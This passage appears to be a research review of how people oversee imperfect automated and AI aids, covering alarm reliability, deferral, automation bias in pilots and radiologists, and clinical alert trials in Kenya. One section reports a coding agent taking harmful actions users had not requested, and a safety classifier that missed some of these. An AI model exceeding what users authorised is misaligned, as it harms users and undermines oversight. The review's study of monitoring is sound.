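Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded where people looked while flying a simulated drone with an aid that warned of failures. When the aid missed failures, people looked less at the ground they were meant to be watching. When it gave false alarms, they were slower to look at the instruments after an alert. These results fit Meyer's distinction better.

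Other experiments do not find that false alarms are worse than misses. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a review of this research, describes a study in which Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an aid that warned of air traffic conflicts. The pilots did better when the aid gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave as many misses as false alarms. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, lowering the share of correct alarms from 90% to 70% reduced unchecked compliance by about 25%. Lowering the share of correct silences from 98% to 93% had a similar effect on reliance.

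Schuler reads Gérard and Manzey's result as showing that people are more sensitive to wrong silences than to wrong alarms. But the share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose to three and a half times its earlier level, from 2% to 7%. In relative terms, people responded about equally to both. Schuler's own analysis of 22 studies found no significant difference between the effect of alarm accuracy on following alarms without checking and the effect of silence accuracy on trusting silence without checking.

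### The 70% threshold

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to examine how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. The studies compared people using an imperfect aid with people working alone. Schuler reports that the benefit shrank as reliability fell and disappeared at about 70%. Below that, people detected problems less accurately with the aid than without it.

The figure comes from a line fitted through very different experiments, and reliability accounted for only 41% of the variation among them. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the two imperfect alarms were both 60% reliable, but only the one with false alarms was clearly worse than no aid. The threshold also depends on how well people do alone, so an aid that would hinder an expert may help someone who can barely read a gauge.

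A larger problem is that reliability here means the share of all cases the aid gets right. When only one output in 100 is wrong, a program that never raises an alarm is 99% reliable but useless. The checker is right on about 95% of outputs, far above the threshold, but 85% of its alarms are false. For rare problems, a hospital needs to know the two predictive values and the harm from each kind of error.

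### The cry-wolf effect

People tend to respond less to alarms after many false ones, which the psychologist Breznitz named "cry wolf" in 1984. Whether this is irrational depends on what else they can do. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and co-authors in which people ran a simulated chemical plant and between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct. When participants could not check alarms, most settled on either following nearly all of them or ignoring nearly all of them, and only those whose alarms were correct half the time or less chose to ignore them. When participants could check, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took more effort. But when their other task became more demanding, they began to ignore alarms again.

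If misses and needless responses are equally bad and only 25% of alarms are correct, the best policy is to ignore every alarm, which is right 75% of the time. A common but less accurate strategy is probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as are correct. Responding to a random 25% of these alarms is right only 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time.

The advice can reverse when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Suppose a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless response, and 25 of every 100 alarms are correct. Responding to all 100 causes 75 units of harm, ignoring them all causes 250, and matching (responding to a random 25%) causes about 206. A nurse who ignored such alarms would be making a serious mistake, even though three in four are false.

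Response rates alone can't show which strategy people are using. If 70% of alarms are real, a person who checks every alarm and acts only on the real ones will respond to 70% of them. This is perfect performance, but it produces the same response rate as matching, where people respond to about 70% of alarms without knowing which are real. Similarly, a group that responds to half its alarms might be half people who respond to every alarm and half people who respond to none. Experiments therefore need to record who checks and how each person's behaviour changes.

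Schuler tested 125 people who looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. As they gained experience, they adjusted their responses to alarms and silences separately and moved towards the strategy that Schuler had calculated to be best. In Schuler's separate work on likelihood information, participants accepted some loss of accuracy to give more attention to a tracking task. This evidence suggests that much of the cry-wolf effect is a reasonable response to a poor alarm and limited time, though Schuler cautions that the calculated strategy needs more testing.

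Alarm fatigue overlaps with the cry-wolf effect, but it also involves the burden of answering the alarms. Most experiments cannot separate distrust from workload, because an aid with more false alarms usually sounds more often. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, one imperfect alarm sounded 72 times and the other eight. The remedy depends on the cause. If staff doubt the alarms, the hospital has to make them more accurate, but if staff lack the time to answer, even accurate alarms may go unanswered.

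### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm does not distinguish a 10% risk from a 90% risk. A likelihood alarm has several levels, so a person can respond at once to a high one and check a low one when time allows. In an early test by Sorkin and co-authors in 1988, included in Schuler's review, six students completed about 8,000 trials of a tracking task and a number-monitoring task, with either an ordinary alarm or a four-level likelihood alarm. The likelihood alarm helped only when the tracking was difficult. In a later radar simulation by Fletcher and co-authors, a graded display changed where people looked and how readily they reported an enemy submarine, but it did not make them better at recognising one.

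Another approach is to tell people the alarm's record. Wang and co-authors found that people used a system for identifying friends and enemies in combat more appropriately when they knew its positive predictive value. Bagheri and Jamieson told people their aid's sensitivity, the share of real faults it detected, but this did not improve performance. One likely reason is that how far to trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are.

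Even trained people struggle to work out the positive predictive value from the sensitivity. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. The physicians got 10% of the answers right when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as counts of patients. If an alert includes the message "15 of the last 100 alerts like this were correct", the nurse doesn't have to do the calculation. In Schuler's experiments, people given likelihood information adjusted to the aid slightly faster than those without it.

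These experiments graded problems by likelihood, not severity. A 10% chance of a fatal drug reaction may deserve attention before a 60% chance of a rash, so a system that uses one colour scale, like the traffic-light alerts later tested in Kenyan clinics, has to combine the two. If staff think a red alert is probably right, when red actually means the problem would be dangerous if real, they may lose trust in an alarm that is working as intended.

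### When the AI defers

Theories of abstention usually assume that a person who knows the AI has deferred will judge the case as they would have without the AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 198 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal.

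An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, but participants did not know it had deferred on every one. The researchers chose the photographs so that the system's prediction was right for half. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions, seeing only that the AI had deferred, only its prediction, both, or neither. Two of the accuracy figures below are calculated from the published averages.

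| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People were more accurate when told that the AI had deferred, and less accurate when shown its prediction. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. People and the AI tended to find the same photographs hard, so people were often already unsure when they saw a wrong prediction. They were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were less confident in their own judgement.

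Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each photograph. Another possible explanation is that people took the absence of the message as a sign that a photograph was easy, since each person saw some photographs with the message and some without. In a real system, a person might see only deferred photographs, and the message could soon lose its effect.

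The experiment also shows how difficult deferred cases can be. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the original photographs correctly, but participants correctly labelled only about 60% of the selected deferred ones.

Medicine often involves several decisions about one patient, and an AI system may abstain on only some of them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

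Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions that might mislead them, but still saw the rest. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld all the wrong ones, plus enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total. The table covers decisions for which the AI's prediction was among those chosen for withholding.

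| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians would leave out about 310 of every 1,000 needed treatments when working without AI and 420 when the AI abstained. They may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still visible may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

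The rise in undertreatment was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or practice could have contributed to the changes. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two AI groups. Undertreatment rose by two percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 among the others. However, those who had used it before were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

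The implication for learning to defer is that a clinician's accuracy depends partly on the system's message. A rule built from records of clinicians working alone could refer too many cases to them, because it would overestimate their accuracy after an abstention. Jabbour and colleagues had an almost perfect way of choosing which predictions to withhold, which no hospital has. A real system would show some wrong predictions, and clinicians might trust those more because the system had not abstained.

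### Doubt expressed in words

A language model's answer can also express doubt. In *“I'm Not Sure, But...”*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. They still followed some of the wrong answers, but fewer. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

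Such wording helps only if the doubt appears mostly on wrong answers. The tests of language models showed that their stated confidence is often a poor guide to accuracy. A model that hedges on everything gives people no way to tell which answers to check, and one that hedges on correct answers may lead them to reject good advice. People may learn to correct for this. Jabbour and colleagues cite work by Li and Steyvers (2026) in which people adjusted to an AI's confidence signals with experience, but people can learn this way only if they find out which answers were right.

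### Frequent faults in the laboratory, rare faults at work

Experimenters make faults common so that they have enough to measure. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment faced 40 failures in 40 minutes. If only one trial in 1,000 had contained a failure, collecting 40 would have taken more than 330 hours. Even a highly reliable laboratory aid fails often by workplace standards. Schuler describes a simulated farm vehicle with a collision warning that was right 95.4% of the time, or about 11 errors per hour of driving.

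Short experiments can establish that a message or a type of error changes behaviour, because the researchers control everything else. They are less useful for predicting the size of the effect on a ward. After each of Dixon and colleagues' trials, a green or red flash showed students whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable the alarm was within minutes. A nurse may never find out that the system missed a patient who was later diagnosed elsewhere. Her reliance on its silence would then stay high, while every false alarm she answered would reduce her compliance.

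Some experiments come closer to working conditions by letting the aid perform well for a long time before it fails. Manzey and co-authors varied the length of this period in a 2012 study and found that people's biases developed over time, and that an error affected behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, also studied the first failure after repeated success. Each participant can experience a first failure only once, so researchers need about 100 participants for each version of the system to estimate the share of people who would miss it to within ten percentage points.

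## Experiments on human checks before a decision or action

An operator check covers every output, whether or not an alarm has sounded. Its value depends on how many wrong outputs the operator catches and how many correct ones they overturn.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and the operator catches 90% of those errors. That leaves 0.5% of cases wrong. If the operator also overturns 2% of the correct outputs, this adds 0.02 × 95% = 1.9%, for a final error rate of 2.4%. The check roughly halves the number of errors, but the operator now causes most of the remaining errors.

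If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the operator catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that the operator overturns, the final error rate is

*w* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

The check reduces errors only if *w* × *c* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *f*. For this operator, that means the system has to be wrong in more than about 2.2% of cases. If the system were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same operator would raise the error rate to 2.1%. The formula counts every error equally, so a hospital might still want the check if it prevents missed cancers but adds needless scans.

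The 90% is also likely to be too high if the operator and the system struggle with the same cases. Suppose software and a radiologist each misread 5% of X-rays when working alone. If their errors are unrelated, both will misread only 0.25%, so the radiologist will catch 95% of the software's errors. But if all the errors fall among the hardest tenth of X-rays, where each is wrong half the time, both will misread 2.5% and the radiologist will catch only half of the software's errors. The two error rates are the same in both situations, so a hospital has to compare the software's and the radiologist's errors on the same X-rays to tell which situation it is in.

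These calculations also assume that the radiologist's judgement stays the same after seeing the software's answer.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation in industrial plants and on flight decks leaves people with the work they do worst. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

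Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Judging the computer's decisions is also difficult. A plant installs a computer because the computer decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. The operator therefore can't repeat its reasoning in time and can only ask whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has little basis for rejecting the computer's answer.

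Operators usually have to take over from an automated system when something has already gone wrong, and the skills they need fade without practice. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, which someone called on in an emergency cannot do. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

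Her paper is mainly an argument, with few measurements, and not all of it applies to decision support. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display may not apply to a radiologist, who has a new scan to read every few minutes. Her point that operators have difficulty checking a system that is usually better than they are still applies.

### Automation bias in simulated flight

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong output despite evidence against it (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error).

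Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of both in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, in which they tracked a target with a joystick and responded to events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

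| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 94% | 82% |
| Missed events among the six the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions that students followed, out of six | 65% | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

The aid was useful overall, but it made students do much worse on the events it got wrong. At these rates, it would stop being useful if it were wrong on one event in five, although students who saw that many errors might have relied on it less.

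The aid gave notice of 94% of events, but students guessed 81% on average, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, so an operator's own account is weak evidence that a check took place.

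A wrong output can do more harm than no output. In their process-control experiment on first failures, Wickens and colleagues let people get used to a perfect aid, then either removed it or made it give a wrong diagnosis. People were less accurate in both cases, but much more so after the wrong diagnosis. This suggests that a system should abstain rather than guess, provided the person knows it has abstained.

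### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

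| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists did not read the same mammograms without suggestions, so some of the difference may be because the 12 with wrong suggestions were harder to read. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it can't show how many errors this causes in practice.

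Newer experiments include readings without AI. In one that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On cases where the AI missed the cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked less at these cancers. The missing marks seem to have affected where they searched, so they had less chance to correct the AI's error.

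Experts may find it easier to dismiss a false mark than to find a cancer the AI left unmarked, because they can inspect the mark. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI had marked some harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI.

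*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar difference among trainee radiologists. Misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while accuracy remained steady among trainees who had completed a period of breast imaging. But early-stage trainees gave only 44% of malignant cases the right BI-RADS rating even when the AI's advice was correct, so inexperience also limited their performance.

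People who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its wrong advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. One group received deliberate errors in a language model's suggestions for half of its cases, and this group reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. Some automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which would also affect a junior doctor checking a senior colleague's work.

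### Whether explanations help

Developers often add explanations so that operators can spot bad reasoning. For images, these usually highlight the areas that most influenced the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and highlighting. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons completed the three conditions in that order, so practice could also have contributed to the gains.

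Average accuracy does not show whether an explanation helps people catch the model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this more directly in 2023 by giving clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. Image explanations did not prevent the bias from lowering the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

A possible reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanation methods produce an approximation after the model has made its prediction, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. To help people notice errors, an explanation also has to look different when the model is wrong. If software highlights the right part of the lung but gives the wrong diagnosis, the highlighting may only make the diagnosis more convincing.

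### Person and system together

A person checking an AI system's output can do better than a person working alone but worse than the system deciding alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

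When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the better one. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below it. One set of experiments used AI systems with the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

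People would have done better on the hotel reviews by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. In the earlier formula, they have a higher *c*, a lower *f*, or both. A hospital that has its least experienced staff check the AI's answers could therefore lose accuracy, especially if it bought the software because those staff needed help.

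Nearly all these experiments predate today's language models, but a newer analysis found the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone.

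In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence had a significant effect, but in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Dividing the work so that people and AI handled different parts was also associated with larger gains over people alone, and with better results relative to whichever of people or AI did better alone. These comparisons are exploratory, because experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

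Neither analysis is enough to decide whether a hospital should keep a human check, because the law may require one and a person might catch a rare but disastrous error that hardly affects average performance. To justify a check for the second reason, a hospital would need to know how often its staff catch such errors.

### Remedies for uncritical approval

Operators can make their own decision before seeing the system's output. This stops the output from influencing their first judgement, though operator and system may still make the same errors on hard cases. Sánchez recommends forming hypotheses before consulting AI, but presents this as part of a conceptual framework, not a tested remedy. Deciding first also takes time, because the operator has to do the whole task and then resolve any disagreement with the system. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall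 performance worse. Operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

Another option is to make operators stop and reflect. Skitka tested ways of doing this in a second flight experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told that they must, and some were also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it. Half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

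Neither the prompt nor an order to verify had a significant effect. Students who had learned about automation bias followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 among those told only that they could verify. That is about a third fewer, but still more than 40% of the wrong instructions. No remedy significantly reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent. Alberdi (2009) warns that training and new procedures do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. For example, the screening readers who looked less at unmarked cancers might have been trying just as hard to find them.

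A second reviewer should help if the two people's errors are unrelated. In the earlier example, a second operator who also caught 90% of errors would cut the remaining errors from 0.5% to 0.05%. In Skitka's experiment, however, pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. The second student saw the same screen and the same advice, and also had multiplication problems to do. People may also put in less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone. A second reviewer might still help if they work separately and see neither the system's advice nor the first reviewer's answer.

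Making operators formally accountable may not change much. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people in general.

A hospital can also plant test errors among the real outputs and record how many the operator catches. It would correct any missed errors before they could affect a patient. If the operator caught 90% of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. The estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and it would not show how often the operator overturns correct outputs.

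Planted errors might also keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators will stop trusting it. The risk depends on how common real errors are. Adding 50 errors to 10,000 outputs that already contain 500 raises the number of errors by a tenth. If the outputs contain only ten real errors, adding 50 makes errors six times as common, and operators may behave differently in the test than they would without it.

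Finally, a hospital can ask for fewer checks and give each one more time. An operator with an hour to review 200 outputs has 18 seconds for each. Reviewing only the 20 that matter most allows three minutes each, but any errors in the other 180 will go through, so the hospital needs a way to select the right 20. Software agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, provide some evidence on how the type of request affects people's responses.

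### Approving a software agent's actions

Claude Code, a product from the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to write software and run commands on a user's computer. It usually asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and that "approval fatigue" led them to pay less attention. The post introduced an alternative in which a language model classifier decides whether to allow or block an action.

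Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that the classifier would become the default on most plans, put the approval rate at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the work plans that Claude presented. Anthropic sells the product and gains if customers can safely leave it running, so its figures need outside confirmation.

As with alarms, the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless, because an attentive user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all the commands were harmless. The rejection rate for plans is consistent with people examining larger, less frequent decisions more carefully, but users may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

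The company's experiment gives more direct evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the full comparison:

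| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This fits the idea that approval becomes a habit, though testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

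The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer protecting their own work might take more care. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score. According to Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

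Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. A model graded the sessions. Users had not been randomly assigned to either method, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

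Under the new arrangement, users still go back to approving actions manually if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and Claude can't make progress. Users will see fewer requests, most of them after signs of trouble, but the experiment did not test whether they examine these more carefully. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its results suggest that this review should not be just one of many approval requests.

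## Trials of alarms and referral in clinics

Few of the experiments described so far affected anyone's treatment. Clinics in Kenya have tried alarms during ordinary visits, and breast-screening programmes in Europe have tried systems that make no prediction when uncertainty is high. An AI system can improve what clinicians write and decide, or how many cancers they find, without making patients healthier, so it matters which of these a study measured.

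### An adviser that waited to be asked

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has trained for three years and is not a doctor. In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its medical records software. When a clinician pressed it, the software sent the patient's notes to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 language models, which returned advice on diagnosis and treatment.

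Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of the button rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians tended not to press it when a case seemed familiar. This weakens the button as a safeguard, because a clinician who has misjudged a familiar-looking case sees no reason to ask for help.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The system's advice was usually good, but the physicians judged it actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those (58%) the clinician appeared to follow at least part of it. The clinicians' own first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, but the advice led them to remove or reduce the risk in only 118 (22%).

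The higher percentage for bad advice may reflect how following advice was counted rather than how persuasive the advice was. An audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing would then count as having followed harmful advice, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

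Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier audit in which Penda's own staff scored 99 pieces of advice from the same version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of this advice was harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards.

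### Green, yellow and red alerts

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks visits automatically. Each time a clinician types in and then leaves one of five parts of the record (the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends GPT-4o everything written so far, a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of each type of alert. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

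| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

Red covers problems that are either likely or dangerous. After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician is free to change nothing.

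Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered a check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Clinicians also waited after each entry in case an alert appeared, until Penda added the green tick to show that the check had finished.

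To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda measured how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the last result was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold and gets a red alert. If she removes the antibiotic, the software checks the record again and probably returns green. If she keeps it, the visit counts as left in red. A high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or disagreed with them.

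Penda gave the new version to about half its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the rest, recording the alerts without showing them. At first, clinicians in both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Penda then coached those who could see the alerts and told each one their rate and how they ranked among their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the rate in shadow mode stayed at about 40%. The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid triggering alerts.

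Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because clinicians can clear some alerts by writing more. By the end, the median note was 600 characters long in the group with alerts and 490 in the other.

The colours did give information about treatment errors. Physicians who later reviewed the notes found such errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red result for treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. A clinician who took green to mean the treatment was right would have been wrong about a third of the time. The colours for the choice of tests had no clear relation to errors.

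### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups of clinicians across 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. They report 39,849 visits, although the groups in their tables add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts.

After the first month, which Penda used for training and adjustments, the group with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI and 35% without, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI, compared with 13.0 without, and some clinicians complained of alarm fatigue.

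These error rates depend on the raters' judgement, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. The physicians also saw only the notes, so fuller notes could have made the same care look better. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the notes, its ratings showed a larger fall in treatment errors (21.5%). Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger fall may be because a language model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

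OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Most of the other researchers worked for Penda, and both companies had an interest in a good result.

The study did not find a clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

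Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. One patient died in each group. The patient who died in the group without AI was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult was running in shadow mode, so the clinician could not see the several red alerts it had produced. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced red alerts with advice to check the infant's breathing and give oxygen. This happened in the first weeks, when the software did not show red alerts reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

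Korom and colleagues report that AI Consult did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases. However, it failed to suggest a safer course in three cases in the AI group, one of which involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Other misses may have gone unreported. The death in the group without AI shows a possible risk of shadow mode.

### The 2026 randomised trial

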